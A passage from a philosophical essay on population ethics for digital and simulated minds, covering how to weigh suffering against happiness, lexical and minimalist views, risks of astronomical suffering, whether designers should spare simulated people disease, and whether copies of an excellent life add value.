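| 10,000 | −810,090 | −895,005 |

At an exchange rate of 1, the terrible lives hardly affect the result. At a rate of 100, the civilization is very good if its other members flourish, but worse than no civilization if their lives are barely good. Its value reaches zero at a rate of 999 if the other lives are at +90 and at a rate of 55.5 if they are at +5. Doubling the population doubles every figure in the table, so the exchange rate can determine whether a larger civilization is better or worse.

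The rate also changes how much improving lives is worth compared with adding more. Turning one life at −90 into a life at +90 is worth as much as adding two excellent lives at a rate of 1, 101 at a rate of 100, and 10,001 at a rate of 10,000. But no finite rate avoids the Very Repugnant Conclusion. At a rate of 100, a trillion people in torment and two quadrillion people at +5 would still be better than A.

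Surveys offer little help in choosing a rate. In research by Caviola and colleagues, participants on average wanted at least three happy people for every unhappy one before they thought a population was better than nothing. In a pilot study, the researchers asked about pressing a button to create a new world in which ten people would generally suffer. The median participant wanted 100 happy people for each one who suffered. Most of these participants would presumably approve of a civilization in which only one life in a thousand was bad.

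But participants barely distinguished mild feelings from extreme ones. They said 72 percent of people had to feel the best bliss imaginable to make up for the rest feeling the worst suffering imaginable. If the happy people were only mildly happy, the figure rose to just 82 percent. It is hard to believe that 82 mildly happy people make up for 18 in the worst agony imaginable, so these answers are a poor guide to how much weight to give terrible lives.

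### Thresholds and minimalist views

Lexical views hold that some suffering is so bad that no amount of happiness can make up for it. Happy lives may still have value on such a view, and adding them is good if nobody suffers that badly. But a future with even one life that contains such suffering would be worse than no future, unless it also prevented something comparably bad.

Minimalist views go further and deny that happiness has any positive value that could offset suffering. Tranquilists, for example, think an experience is as good as it can be if free of any craving for things to be different. Antifrustrationists think that satisfying a desire is no better than never having had it. On these views, the best possible outcome is one without problems, whether that is a perfectly content civilization or an empty universe. A minimalist can still value a person's life for what it does for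 others, such as relieving their suffering.

These views give very different answers about whether a civilization should grow.

| View | Adding a happy life | Adding a terrible life | Doubling a happy population with a few terrible lives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total | Better | Worse | Better if total welfare is positive |
| Asymmetry | Not better | Worse | Not better, and perhaps worse |
| Weighted | Better | Much worse | Depends on the exchange rate |
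| Lexical | Can be better | Worse than any number of happy lives can offset | Worse |
| Minimalist | Not better | Worse | Worse |

(The table leaves out effects on other people.)

Vinding argues that the burden of proof should fall on those who say happiness can outweigh suffering. He finds it unclear what that claim means or what justifies it. The comparison is easier to understand within a single life, since people sometimes accept pain for the sake of something they will enjoy. It's harder to see how one person's joy makes up for another's agony. But anyone who compares outcomes has to make trade-offs between people, even if only between one person's agony and another's discomfort.

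Minimalist views can also have unpleasant implications. If they let small harms add up, creating many miserable lives could be an improvement as long as it slightly reduced the suffering of enough other people. Ajantaival accepts this but considers it less repugnant than creating miserable lives to give other people pleasure. Most people would probably agree with him but still find both trades terrible.

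### Mogensen's argument

It may seem that only someone with an unusual moral outlook would accept a lexical threshold. Mogensen (2022), in *The weight of suffering*, shows that one follows from five premises that many people find plausible:

- Any two populations are comparable, so at least one of them is at least as good as the other.
- If one population is at least as good as a second, and the second is at least as good as a third, the first is at least as good as the third.
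- The ranking of two populations doesn't depend on people who are unaffected by the choice.
- Some number of tortured lives is worse than any number of lives that are almost, but not quite, worth living.
- However many good lives we add to a population, adding enough bad ones as well makes the result worse than adding nobody. This is true even if the bad lives are only just worse than nothing.

For example, the fourth premise could involve ten billion tortured lives, and the lives not quite worth living could be at −1.

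1. Suppose that one tortured life were at least as good as some number of lives at −1, say a million. Two tortured lives would then be at least as good as two million, and so on up to ten billion tortured lives, which would be at least as good as ten million billion lives at −1. This contradicts the fourth premise. So even one tortured life is worse than any number of lives at −1.
2. Now add any number of wonderful lives to the population. By the fifth premise, there is some number of lives at −1 that would make this addition bad overall.
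3. Replace those lives at −1 with one tortured life. By the first step, this makes things even worse. So the wonderful lives can't make up for one tortured life, however many of them there are.

Mogensen doesn't endorse this conclusion, and most of his paper is about which premise to give up. He can't take rejecting the second seriously. If we reject the third, the value of creating people could depend on lives we cannot affect, which is also a drawback of the average view.

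Mogensen finds it plausible that some populations aren't comparable, but rejecting the first premise doesn't help much, because the argument would still show that some number of tortured lives outweighs any amount of happiness. He uses an estimate from Newberry of 10²⁸ future people. If the number of tortured lives needed is ten billion, a future that large would contain that many even if each person's chance of such a life were only one in a billion billion.

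A total utilitarian would reject the fourth premise. Ten billion people at −90 each have a total welfare of −9 × 10¹¹, while the 10¹⁴ people in C, at −1 each, have a total of −10¹⁴. C's total is more than a hundred times as negative, so the total view ranks C lower. This ranking is the Reverse Repugnant Conclusion, and many people will find it as hard to accept as a lexical threshold.

The remaining option is to reject the fifth premise, which means that some lives are so good that they can make up for any number of lives just below zero. One theory with this implication gives each life two scores, one for deep goods such as autonomy and meaning, and one for trivial pleasures and pains. It adds up each score across people and uses the trivial total only to break ties between populations with equal deep totals. Lives just above or below zero differ from zero only in their trivial score, so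 no number of them can outweigh a higher deep total. The theory avoids the Repugnant Conclusion for the same reason.

Rejecting the fifth premise may be the easiest option to accept for someone who hopes for a large digital future. A civilization might run enormous numbers of tiny minds with slightly bad lives, and if the premise is true, enough of them would outweigh everything else it achieved. But it seems odd that no number of slightly bad lives could matter more than a small difference in meaning or autonomy.

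Mogensen thinks the greatest drawback of accepting his conclusion is that it seems to make the extinction of all sentient life desirable, since some future person will almost certainly have a tortured life. In the Center for Reducing Suffering's *Comments on Mogensen’s “The weight of suffering”*, Vinding denies that this follows. The conclusion is only that good lives can't make up for tortured ones. A person who accepts it can also think that killing people, violating their rights or thwarting their preferences is very bad. Humanity might also reduce suffering overall, for instance by abolishing it among animals, and if sentient life evolved again after an extinction, things could be worse than before.

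These are good reasons not to infer that someone should try to destroy the world. They apply less to the decision to create simulated populations, because declining to create them kills nobody and thwarts nobody's plans. If one tortured life outweighs any number of happy ones, a careful designer would have strong reason not to start a civilization of 10³⁰ people, unless it prevented comparable suffering elsewhere.

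### Empty worlds and pinpricks

Many people think an empty universe would be a terrible loss, even if nobody died to bring it about. Vinding suggests that evolution has biased us in favor of existence, and that we may confuse the absence of people with death and murder. He proposes starting from a universe without people and asking whether creating a world like ours would be an improvement. This test is fair because it removes any violence from the example. But someone could start from an empty universe and still think it would be good to create a flourishing world, especially one without tortured lives.

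A related objection, from the Effective Altruism Forum post *Against negative utilitarianism*, is that avoiding pain is obviously not all that matters, because preventing a pinprick is less valuable than creating an unimaginably large amount of happiness. This is a strong objection to simple negative utilitarianism, on which we should minimize total suffering. It is weaker against lexical views, on which happiness can make up for a pinprick and only the worst suffering cannot be outweighed.

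In a counterexample by the philosopher Johan Gustafsson, some people are tortured in one outcome, and a huge number of otherwise blissful people suffer pinpricks in the other. If only the sum of suffering matters, enough pinpricks make the blissful outcome worse. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Reply to Gustafsson* points out that the torture outcome is worse on many lexical views, because they count torture as worse than any number of pinpricks.

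A lexical view needs a threshold beyond which no amount of happiness can make up for suffering. If only the very worst torture lies beyond it, the view might imply accepting vast amounts of slightly milder torture to prevent one such case. If more common kinds of severe pain do too, nearly every realistic population will contain some, and the view will have much the same implications as simple negative utilitarianism. It also isn't clear how much happiness could justify a one-in-a-trillion chance of a tortured life if no amount could make up for an actual one. People regularly accept tiny risks of agony for minor pleasures, such as driving somewhere for fun. A defender can reply that accepting a risk for oneself doesn't entitle anyone to impose it on others, but driving for fun also puts other people at risk.

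Critics also suspect that lexical views result from scope neglect, the same trouble grasping large numbers that may distort intuitions about the Repugnant Conclusion. Vinding (2022), in *Reply to the scope neglect objection against value lexicality*, contrasts this with "intensity neglect", our difficulty imagining extreme suffering, which may lead us to underestimate how much worse it is than mild discomfort. Both biases seem real, but scope neglect would favor lexical views, while intensity neglect would count against them.

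### Longtermism without new people

The Asymmetry can support longtermism even for someone who is neutral about creating happy people, because it gives us reason to prevent miserable lives however far away they are. Person-affecting views may otherwise give little reason to care about a vast digital future. On these views, an outcome can only be better if it is better for someone, and almost anything we do changes which people will be born, so we may be unable to make future people better off.

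In *Prudential Longtermism*, Gustafsson and Kosonen instead argue that some people alive now might still be alive in the far future, and that most of their expected welfare could lie there. If aging stopped but the risk of death stayed at 0.13 percent a year, life expectancy would be about 770 years. A 30-year-old with more than an 8 percent chance of benefiting from this would have more expected years of life after the next century than during it.

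Uploading, or living on as an emulation, could give people much more, but one very long simulation may not be enough. Gustafsson and Kosonen think our concern for a future self plausibly depends on how closely its psychology is connected to ours. If each year's self forgets even a little, the connection eventually becomes very weak. By their standard, the distant future would far outweigh the next century only if the simulated person kept 99.9999 percent of their psychology each year.

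Copies avoid this problem. Suppose you could have either one simulation that runs for four happy years or two that run for three happy years each. Gustafsson and Kosonen argue that two would be better for you. A four-year copy and a one-year copy seem at least as good for you as the four-year copy alone. Two three-year copies seem better still, since the shorter life gains two years and the longer one loses only one. Since copies can make further copies, even a small chance of uploading could make most of a person's expected welfare lie in the far future.

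This means the choice between number and quality arises again within a single person's interests. By the same reasoning, a huge number of copies of you with barely good lives could be better for you than a few copies with wonderful ones. Gustafsson and Kosonen accept this. Someone who became neutral about creating people because they wanted to avoid such conclusions could reasonably refuse to add up welfare across copies, which would make the case for longtermism much weaker.

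### Risks of astronomical suffering

A risk of astronomical suffering, or s-risk, is a risk of much more suffering than has occurred on Earth so far. The term is common among researchers at the Center on Long-Term Risk, a group that Brian Tomasik helped found. Tomasik has long worried that a civilization able to settle space could also multiply suffering, for example by spreading wild animals to other planets or by running simulations whose inhabitants can feel pain.

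Simulated populations add to these worries because they could be so large, which is also why they figure in Bostrom's calculations. Computers that can support 10²³ happy lives per century could support as many miserable ones, and a mind in agony would be as easy to copy as a happy one. Designers might also create pains worse than any human can feel.

Simulated suffering could occur without anyone wanting it. Scientists might simulate evolution in so much detail that the simulated animals really suffered, or companies might run digital workers without caring how they felt. Suffering could also be deliberate. A dictator could punish enemies in a simulation long after their bodies had died, and one side in a conflict could threaten to create suffering to force concessions from the other.

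Skeptics reply that few people would choose to use much energy to create misery. This is a good reason to expect terrible lives to be rare, but in a large enough population even rare lives are numerous. If one in a trillion of Newberry's 10²³ lives per century were terrible, there would be 10¹¹ terrible lives each century, about as many as all the humans who have ever lived. If one in a thousand were terrible, there would be 10²⁰.

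A total utilitarian would also want to prevent these lives, but would accept them if a sufficiently happy civilization required them. A person with a high exchange rate might prefer a smaller civilization, or none, if that were the only way to avoid them. Some philosophers also doubt that repeating the same suffering in many copies makes it much worse. In *Ethical analysis of purported risks and disasters*, Simon Knutsson argues that we should consider such risks together, since measures that reduce one may increase another. For instance, helping humanity survive could make it more likely that someone eventually runs these simulations.

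## Should simulated people be spared disease?

In *Digital People Would Be An Even Bigger Deal* (Cold Takes), Karnofsky points out that people on Earth get cancer even if everyone would prefer that they didn't, while digital people need not have it if they and others don't want it. Whoever controls a virtual environment chooses the signals that reach its inhabitants, and could also leave out hunger, violence and debilitating pain. Karnofsky thinks it should be possible to eliminate disease altogether. But the same control would let a server's owner inflict any illness on anyone running there, so he also thinks a world of digital people would need effective enforcement of basic human rights.

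The way designers build a simulated world determines how far disease in it is their choice. In a world like a video game, programmers specify what can happen to a body, so people fall ill only if someone has programmed the illness. In a world simulated from its physics upward, the designers would set only the laws and the starting conditions, and microbes and tumors might evolve without anyone planning them. Bostrom (2003), in *Are you living in a computer simulation?*, describes "ancestor simulations", which recreate the whole mental history of humankind. He expects their designers to save computing power by filling in microscopic detail only when someone is about to observe it. Unsimulated microbes could not cause infections in such a world, so the program would have to determine who fell ill.

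Philosophers of religion distinguish moral evils, such as murder, from natural evils, such as earthquakes and disease, which no human being chooses. In *Natural evil*, the philosopher Barry Dainton argues that if we live in a simulation, its designers put diseases in our world, just as game designers put violence in the Grand Theft Auto games. He offers this to religious believers as a way to reconcile disease with a good God. God would have made the underlying reality, and less admirable beings would have misused their freedom by creating our world. Facal (2024), in *The Problem of Evil and the Simulation Hypothesis*, quotes the philosopher Dustin Crummett, who calls this a "subsumption theodicy" because it treats apparently natural evils as somebody's wrongdoing. (A theodicy explains why a good creator would allow evil.) This should trouble anyone planning to create simulated people, because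 they would be in the position of the wrongdoers.

### Are creators who include disease cruel?

The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel (2024), in *Let's Hope We're Not Living in a Simulation*, puts the probability that we live in a simulation at only 0.1 to 1 percent, but he asks what we should think of our creators if we do. Our world contains tooth decay, bad backs and children who die painfully of cancer. If the creators can't prevent these things, he argues, they have made a terrible design mistake, since a world with billions of people able to suffer "needs a good user interface". He thinks it more likely that they can but prefer not to, because the power to design a world suggests the power to adjust it. That would make them cruel, or at best grossly irresponsible.

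He also thinks their responsibility for the suffering makes the world worse than it would be if the same suffering had natural causes. A child's death by murder or neglect is worse than a death by unforeseeable accident, even though the child dies in both cases.

Chalmers replies that this is the old problem of evil, which arises for any creator, whether or not the creator used a computer. He finds the traditional answers about as convincing or unconvincing here as in the original problem. One is that our world may contain enough good to outweigh the evil, so that creating it, possibly alongside other good worlds, was better than not creating it. Chalmers suspects that if we have a creator, the creator is at best morally imperfect, but he isn't sure that this would make things worse for us. We already know how much suffering there is, and a creator might give us more hope of an afterlife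 as well as more reason to fear a sudden end.

This is a reasonable answer to what we should hope, but it does little to help someone decide what to create. Suppose a world would have a total welfare of +100 with a disease and +110 without it. Creating the world with the disease is better than creating nothing, but that is a poor defense if the designer could have created the healthier world with the same computers. The suggestion about "other good worlds" helps only a creator with computing power to spare, because otherwise a world with the disease takes up hardware that could have run one without it.

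Facal uses disease as evidence that we don't live in a simulation. He reasons that only a highly cooperative civilization could build a simulation on this scale, and that cooperative species tend to extend moral concern to more and more beings. He cites the abolition of slavery and judicial torture, the spread of voting rights and the growing concern for animals. Simulators with a longer history than ours would therefore probably care about simulated people and spare them pointless suffering. Since our world is full of such suffering, we probably don't live in a simulation. He stresses that this argument only lowers the probability that we do, and that he cannot say by how much.

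Facal's argument is weakest in its step from cooperation to kindness towards beings who have nothing to offer in return. Humans have widened their moral concern, but they have also farmed animals on an enormous scale. The argument also assumes that benevolent simulators would refuse to create a world like ours. They might instead accept the defense Chalmers mentions, that a world with more good than evil is worth creating. Facal rejects the possibility that our simulator is one malevolent individual, arguing that simulating a universe would take more resources than one person is likely to have. This is less reassuring given Bostrom's shortcuts, since he estimates that simulating all of human mental history would take between 10³³ and 10³⁶ computing operations, which a computer with the mass of a planet could perform in a millionth of a second.

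### History and medical research

Wikipedia's *Suffering in simulations* lists several explanations for suffering that Chalmers considers under the name "simulation theodicy". Suffering might test people morally, or help them develop empathy, courage and resilience. It might make a simulation more realistic and engaging. It might also result from technical limits, or from motives that we can't understand. These are all worth considering as excuses for our own possible creators, but a designer can't use the appeal to mysterious motives, because they presumably know what the simulation is for.

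Realism is the most straightforward reason to include disease, since a simulation without the plague could not accurately reproduce the history of Europe. Bostrom considers whether advanced civilizations might all prohibit ancestor simulations because of the suffering they inflict. He replies that, from our present point of view, it isn't clear that creating a human race is immoral, since we tend to think our own existence has great value. Utopia or Dystopia's *The Ethics of a Simulated Universe* (2013) suggests that the suffering may be a more serious objection than Bostrom appears to believe.

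Dainton (2002), in *Innocence Lost*, is closer to Bostrom. He argues that human misery has been immense, but so has human happiness, and most people are glad to have existed. The inhabitants of an ancestor simulation would feel the same way, so he asks whether it might be wrong not to run one. A defender of the total view could agree, if human history has had more good than bad. But they would still have to compare rerunning history, diseases included, with other uses of the computer, such as simulating people who never get ill. On Bostrom's figures, a planet-sized machine could run at least a million human histories every second, each with about 100 billion people, and it is hard to see what a historian would learn from the millionth simulated smallpox epidemic.

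Medical research is a better reason to simulate disease, because the suffering might prevent more suffering elsewhere. Dainton points out that only an all-knowing being may be able to predict how a complicated living system will behave, so researchers may have to build one and watch it. Gualeni (2021), in *A Theodicy for Artificial Universes*, accepts that benevolent creators might run a painful simulation if they expected the knowledge to bring much greater benefits. He notes that people use similar reasoning to justify animal experiments. Facal answers that researchers could have used simulated subjects who feel nothing. That would work for studying how an infection spreads through a city, but it might not work for studying depression or chronic pain, where researchers want to understand what the patient feels.

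Researchers could also ask for volunteers. Sentience Institute's *Simulations and Catastrophic Risks* suggests that testing in simulations could be more ethical than other testing if it reduced participants' suffering or allowed them to consent. Karnofsky imagines digital people making copies of themselves to try out meditation or a move to another city. A patient's relative might do the same to test a drug. Consent before copying may not be enough, because the copy who wakes up ill might change its mind, so a decent experiment would let it stop. Schwitzgebel asks of our own world, "What kind of ethics review board approves of this experiment?" The same question applies to creating a population of patients who never volunteered and do not know they are in a study, which none of this would justify.

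### Character and freedom

Illness can make people braver, and caring for the sick can make them kinder. Religious thinkers have long argued that people need some hardship to develop, and Dainton allows that even an ideal world might contain a few natural evils for "soul-building". On the total view, these benefits could in principle outweigh the harm. For example, a disease that lowered the welfare of 5 percent of the population by 20 points each would do more good than harm if it raised everyone else's welfare by slightly more than one point.

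But disease is a very inefficient way to build character. Tay-Sachs disease kills small children, who can't learn courage from it. Their parents may become more compassionate, or they may just be devastated. Schwitzgebel considers the philosopher Eleonore Stump's suggestion that God gives each person only the suffering that offers them the best chance to flourish. He replies that someone who didn't already believe in God's goodness would hardly conclude this from looking at the world. If a simulated child dies to improve the neighbors' characters, the child is used as a means and gets nothing in return.

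Simulated people could also develop courage and patience without disease, by attempting difficult mathematics, raising children, failing at things they cared about, or exploring places that frightened them. Hedonists would ask only whether these activities made people happier. Objective-list theorists might value getting through a real illness as an achievement, but they would have to weigh it against the friendships and projects that illness cuts short.

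An appeal to freedom is even weaker, at least for disease. Believers often explain murder by saying that God could not give people free will and also guarantee that they would always use it well. Facal doubts that this explanation works for natural evils such as disease. Karnofsky suggests that designers of simulated worlds could make punches and gunshots impossible by not transmitting the signals. This would protect people but take a choice away from anyone who wanted to throw a punch, whereas removing cancer would not take away anyone's choice.

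People should arguably decide for themselves what counts as a disease. Many deaf people, for example, don't regard deafness as a defect and would not want a designer to eliminate it for them. This is a good reason to let people control their own bodies, but not to impose an illness on people who would rather be without it. A virtual world could give each person a setting for illness, which they could leave on if they wished.

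Dainton's example of a harmless deception has the same structure. An overworked person in the twenty-second century takes a two-day trip to a simulation of England during the Napoleonic wars and believes it is real while there. If the traveler catches a virtual fever, nothing is obviously wrong with that, because the traveler chose the trip. The inhabitants of an ancestor simulation made no such choice, and they couldn't ask to have their illnesses switched off, because they wouldn't know there was anyone to ask.

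### When designers have less control

The designers might not be able to remove disease. Gualeni describes creators who can't fully predict or influence what happens in their simulation, and who might not have expected conscious beings to appear in it at all. Once such beings existed, switching off the computer might be comparable to genocide, so the creators could be morally unable to stop the simulation or repair it.

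Gualeni thinks this could excuse the first such simulation, but that its creators would not be allowed to run more after seeing how much its inhabitants suffered. That seems right, though rather generous to the creators, since designers who know in advance that they will be unable to intervene have a reason not to begin. Facal suggests that they could at least build in an automatic stop that ends the simulation if the suffering becomes unbearable. This would prevent further suffering but also kill everyone, including people with excellent lives. An automatic pause, followed by treatment, would be much better if the designers could manage it.

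It isn't clear how different from ours a world would have to be to contain much less disease. Dainton asks whether its designers could keep our laws of nature and choose better starting conditions, or whether they would need slightly different laws or occasional secret interventions. Some helpful changes look small. Humans have one copy of TP53, a gene that suppresses tumors, while elephants, which rarely get cancer, have twenty. A designer who could simulate human cells in full could presumably give people more copies, although this might have side effects. Designers have the least technical excuse for disease in the simulations that most longtermists have in mind, where they build pleasant virtual surroundings for digital minds and don't need to simulate cells.

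### Appearing ill and feeling ill

A simulation can show a disease without making anyone suffer from it. Bostrom discusses "shadow-people", whom the computer simulates only in enough detail to stop the real inhabitants from noticing anything odd. Designers who wanted a realistic plague could let shadow-people catch it. They could also give a conscious person a cough and a fever without the usual misery.

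Both methods have problems. Bostrom says it isn't obvious that anything could behave exactly like a human without being conscious, and Chalmers also doubts it. If nothing could, a sufficiently convincing shadow-person would be conscious, and so another patient. The other inhabitants would suffer too, because a mother who lost a shadow-child would grieve as much as any other mother. She would also have spent years loving a child who wasn't conscious, which many people would consider a serious harm even if she never found out.

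Bostrom also mentions the "farfetched" possibility that simulators skip the painful parts of people's lives and give them false memories of having suffered. He adds that you can take this idea seriously only when you aren't suffering. Facal objects that remembering past pain can be painful, so the false memories would bring back some of the suffering the simulators had avoided.

Gualeni suggests that creators with complete control could let simulated people suffer, collect data, and then rewind the simulation and edit the suffering out. He says that, in the inhabitants' experience, it would never have happened. This seems wrong, because the computer would still have simulated the pain and someone would have felt it at the time, even if no one remembered it. Similarly, an operation without anesthetic is still painful if the surgeon later gives the patient a drug to forget it.

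Pain also protects people from injury. It makes them take their hands off hot stoves and rest broken legs, and people born unable to feel it often injure themselves badly. Removing pain from an otherwise ordinary virtual body might therefore make its owner's life worse. But pain protects people only because their bodies are fragile, and a designer could make virtual bodies sturdier. If a virtual stove couldn't damage a virtual hand, the pain of touching it would serve no purpose. Where some danger remained, a strong urge to pull away might protect people without agony. Much of the pain of disease doesn't protect people anyway, since a patient with advanced cancer, for example, usually can't do anything about the tumor.

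Disease would still harm simulated people if it were painless. An illness that killed them at thirty would deprive them of most of their lives, and one that slowly destroyed their memories would take away their friendships and plans. Hedonists would count only the lost happiness as a harm, while desire and objective-list theorists would have further reasons to want a cure.

### Are people harmed if they would not otherwise exist?

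Designers might say that nobody has any grounds for complaint. Suppose they can start one of two worlds, the first with a hereditary disease that affects some people and the second without it. The disease influences who survives and who has children with whom, so after a few generations the two worlds contain entirely different people. A patient in the first world has a life well worth living, with a welfare level of +60. She would never have existed in the second world, so it is hard to say how the designers have harmed her. Parfit called this the non-identity problem. It also makes the case of the woman with the vitamin deficiency difficult, because the child who gets migraines would not have existed if the woman had waited.

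The problem is less serious for simulated people than for that child. Digital minds begin as files, and the designers could often run the same file in a world without the disease. In that case, the patient at +60 could have been at +80, so the disease has made her worse off. This is clearest for emulations of people who already exist. For a mind that grows up inside the simulation, whether it would be the same person without the disease depends on how much of its early development the designers could keep the same.

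Designers could also cure the disease later. Parents of a child with an incurable condition may never be able to do this, but someone who controls a virtual body could do it on any day. Once the patient exists, she will be worse off tomorrow if the designers leave her ill than if they cure her. So even if the non-identity problem excuses them for starting a world with a disease in it, it doesn't excuse them for failing to treat people afterwards.

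A research laboratory might reply that it would never have created the patient if it had intended to cure her, and that she is better off, or at least no worse off, existing with the illness than not existing at all. But creating someone for a purpose doesn't settle what you may do to her once she exists, and people don't accept this reasoning in other cases. Parents who had a daughter only because they wanted a servant would not be entitled to keep her as one, even if she was glad to be alive.

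In some cases, though, any change really would produce different people, and no later cure is possible. On the total and average views, a world with a healthy person at +80 is still better than one with a different person at +60, at least if the number of people stays the same. Some philosophers instead say that giving a person a painful condition harms her even if she is not worse off than she would otherwise have been. This explains why creating the patient is wrong, but it may imply that ordinary parents act wrongly too, since every child will sometimes be ill. A defender could answer that ordinary parents cannot have a child who is never ill, while the designers may have that option.

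Others would accept that nobody has been wronged as long as the patients' lives are worth living. Dainton thinks that lives worth living are worth creating, even if they have less value than other lives. This may be right about the choice between creating someone and creating nobody, but it doesn't follow that designers may pick the worse of two worlds when they could create the better one without giving anything up.

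### What creators owe the people they create

Gualeni argues that creating simulated people could be even more ethically problematic than having children. Parents play some part in producing a child, but software developers make decisions about both the simulated people and their world. A fairer comparison is with a mother who could vaccinate her child against every disease for free. If she refused because illness is natural, or because the child's life would still be good on balance, most people would call it neglect.

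Schwitzgebel reaches a similar conclusion. He argues that our creators, if we have any, would be responsible both for our existence and for how happy or miserable we are, and so "they owe us benevolence". In earlier work with Mara Garza, he argued that people who create artificial minds like ours would probably have duties to them that they don't have to human strangers, similar to a parent's duties to a child. One reason a child's parents, rather than other adults, have to feed her is that they brought her into existence. On this view, creating simulated people would likewise give their creators duties to them, contrary to the common thought that simulated people owe their creators everything and should be grateful for whatever they get.

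But parents don't have to give their children the best possible lives. They may live in an ordinary town and send their children to an ordinary school. If the analogy holds, designers would not have to raise everyone to +90 either, but they would have to protect them from serious, preventable harm. According to IEET's *Abolition and the Simulation Argument*, the British philosopher David Pearce goes further and thinks there is a strong moral imperative to work towards abolishing suffering in all sentient life. A designer could reject that goal and still think that a trillion people should be spared a disease that a software change could remove.

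Creators' duties would be of little use to simulated people if nobody enforced them. Bostrom points out that even a civilization that agreed ancestor simulations were immoral would need a way to stop people from running them. Dainton doubts that a ban on lifelike simulations would last. The public and powerful companies would want them for entertainment, most people would not take the issue seriously until they had tried the technology, and nobody could guarantee that a later generation would keep the ban. A forum post titled *Summary of key arguments* calls for a narrower ban on creating artificial suffering. This would be easier to defend than a ban on all lifelike simulations, because people could still visit simulations of the past for entertainment. But it would be about as hard to enforce, since inspectors would have to know what was running on every powerful computer.

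Karnofsky suggests that a virtual environment could permanently protect basic rights by making certain changes impossible for anyone inside it. The same method could prevent a later ruler from bringing disease back. But it could also make a mistake permanent, and a dictator could use it to stay in power, so Karnofsky recommends patience before locking anything in.

### How many missing lives equal a disease?

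Suppose a digital civilization has 10¹² people, each with a welfare of +80 when healthy. A disease affects 5 percent of them and lowers each patient's welfare by 20 points, to +60. The 5 × 10¹⁰ patients lose 10¹² points in total, which equals the combined welfare of 12.5 billion healthy people. On the total view, the disease is therefore as bad as the absence of that many healthy people, and curing four patients adds as much welfare as creating one healthy person.

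If removing the disease takes computing power that could have run more people, a total utilitarian should be willing to give up to 1.25 percent of the population to remove it. A civilization of 987.5 billion healthy people has a total of 7.9 × 10¹³, the same as the trillion with the disease. If the cure reduces the population by less than that, the smaller and healthier civilization is better. In most virtual worlds the reduction would probably be close to zero, because leaving an illness out of a program takes no more computing power than putting it in.

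Other views differ on the exchange. This table again uses a critical level of 10 and the same formula for the variable-value view. Only the two figures within a row can be compared with each other.

| View | Loss from the disease | Loss from 1.25 × 10¹⁰ missing people |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 10¹² | 10¹² |
| Average | 1 | 0 |
| Critical-level | 10¹² | 8.75 × 10¹¹ |
| Variable-value | 5 × 10¹¹ | 2.5 × 10¹¹ |

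On the average view, no number of missing people would equal the disease if there are no other lives in the universe. The disease lowers the average from 80 to 79, but the missing people would have had the same welfare as everyone else, so their absence does not change the average. Critical-level and variable-value views allow an exchange, but at a different rate. With a critical level of 10, each missing person is a loss of only 70 points, so about 14.3 billion missing people would equal the disease. On the variable-value formula, the figure is about 25 billion.

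People who are neutral about creating happy lives would also reject allowing disease so that more people can exist, because they don't count the missing people as a loss. They would call the disease bad if the same patients could have been healthy, but would find that harder to say if the cure meant creating different people. Minimalists agree that the missing people are no loss and object to whatever suffering the disease causes. A lexical view could go either way, depending on whether the illness is ever terrible enough to pass the threshold.

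A different objection is that creators have duties to each person they create. A father can't make up for neglecting a sick child by having another healthy one. Likewise, if designers owe each patient a cure, adding 12.5 billion people doesn't fulfill that duty, even if it makes the world better in some other respect. On this view the size of the civilization doesn't matter much either, because a patient's claim is just as strong when 95 percent of a trillion people are well as it would be if she were the only person.

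The total view is also indifferent to how a disease spreads its harm. These three diseases each cost the civilization 10¹² points:

| Disease | People affected | Loss to each | Each patient's welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | Everyone | 1 | +79 |
| Serious | 5 percent | 20 | +60 |
| Terrible | 1 percent | 100 | −20 |

Most people would not be indifferent between giving everybody something like a cold and giving ten billion people lives that are worse than nothing. If lives below zero were given extra weight at an exchange rate of 100, the terrible disease would be about twenty times as bad as either of the others. But the mild and serious diseases would still count as equally bad, because all those patients still have good lives. To give the serious disease more weight, the rate would have to apply to suffering within a life, even when the life as a whole is good. If the 20 points that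 each patient loses consist entirely of felt suffering, then at a rate of 100 the serious disease would count as a loss of 10¹⁴, more than all the happiness in the civilization.

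## Is a copy of an excellent life worth as much as the first?

Designers who found one excellent simulated life could copy it and run it as many times as their hardware allowed. If each copy is worth as much as the original, they would not have to choose between number and quality. Such copying would produce a monoculture, a future made up almost entirely of identical copies of one or a few very good lives.

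### Why most theories favor copies

MacAskill thinks a monoculture would be a great loss, and he is working with Christian Tarsney on a theory that explains why. In his draft, Forethought's *The Saturation View* (2026), he compares two worlds of the same size. In Variety, a vast number of people lead very good lives that differ greatly in personality, interests and accomplishments. In Homogeneity, everyone is an exact copy of the best-off person in Variety. He finds Variety better, but almost every prominent theory ranks Homogeneity higher, because almost every theory accepts two principles:

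- Pareto: if the same people exist in two worlds, and one world is better for some of them and worse for none, that world is better.
- Anonymity: two worlds with the same number of people at each welfare level are equally good.

Suppose Variety contains only a painter at +90, a mathematician at +88 and a sailor at +86. Raising the mathematician and the sailor to +90 would be an improvement, by Pareto. The resulting world would have three people at +90, and so would a world with three copies of the painter, so those two worlds are equally good, by Anonymity. The world with three copies of the painter is therefore better than Variety.

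The total, average, critical-level and variable-value formulas all satisfy both principles, since they use only the number of people and their welfare levels. Anyone who prefers Variety must think something else matters too. Until now nobody has had to decide whether it does, because institutions that tried to make people alike usually also made them worse off. Copying would allow people to be alike without being worse off.

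A reader of MacAskill's later post *The Saturation View: responses to the comments* points out that designers may not be able to copy the best life in isolation. If friendship is good in itself, a friendship with your own clone might be worth less than one with somebody different. Designers would then have to copy whole communities. The reader finds repeating an improved Earth much less troubling than repeating one person. Copying communities makes the monoculture more attractive but does not remove it.

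### Would a copy have its own experience?

Copies would be worthless if running the same mind twice produced only one experience. In *Quantity of experience*, Bostrom (2006) argues against this view, which he calls Unification, and defends Duplication, the view that two brains in identical states have two experiences, even though the experiences feel exactly the same.

Suppose someone is about to copy a brain in severe pain. If Unification is true, the copy adds no pain, so a hedonist has no moral reason not to make it. Bostrom finds it far-fetched that torturing a person could be less wrong because an exact copy of their brain state exists somewhere else. The universe may be infinite, in which case random processes would almost certainly produce every possible human brain state somewhere. On Unification, we could then never add pain or pleasure to the world, because every experience would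 exist whatever we did.

Bostrom could find only one published defender of Unification, Zuboff, who argued that all conscious life belongs to a single person. Unification is hard to accept. It implies that your brain might start producing experience at 10:32 tonight, because it had entered a state that never occurs anywhere else, and stop two minutes later.

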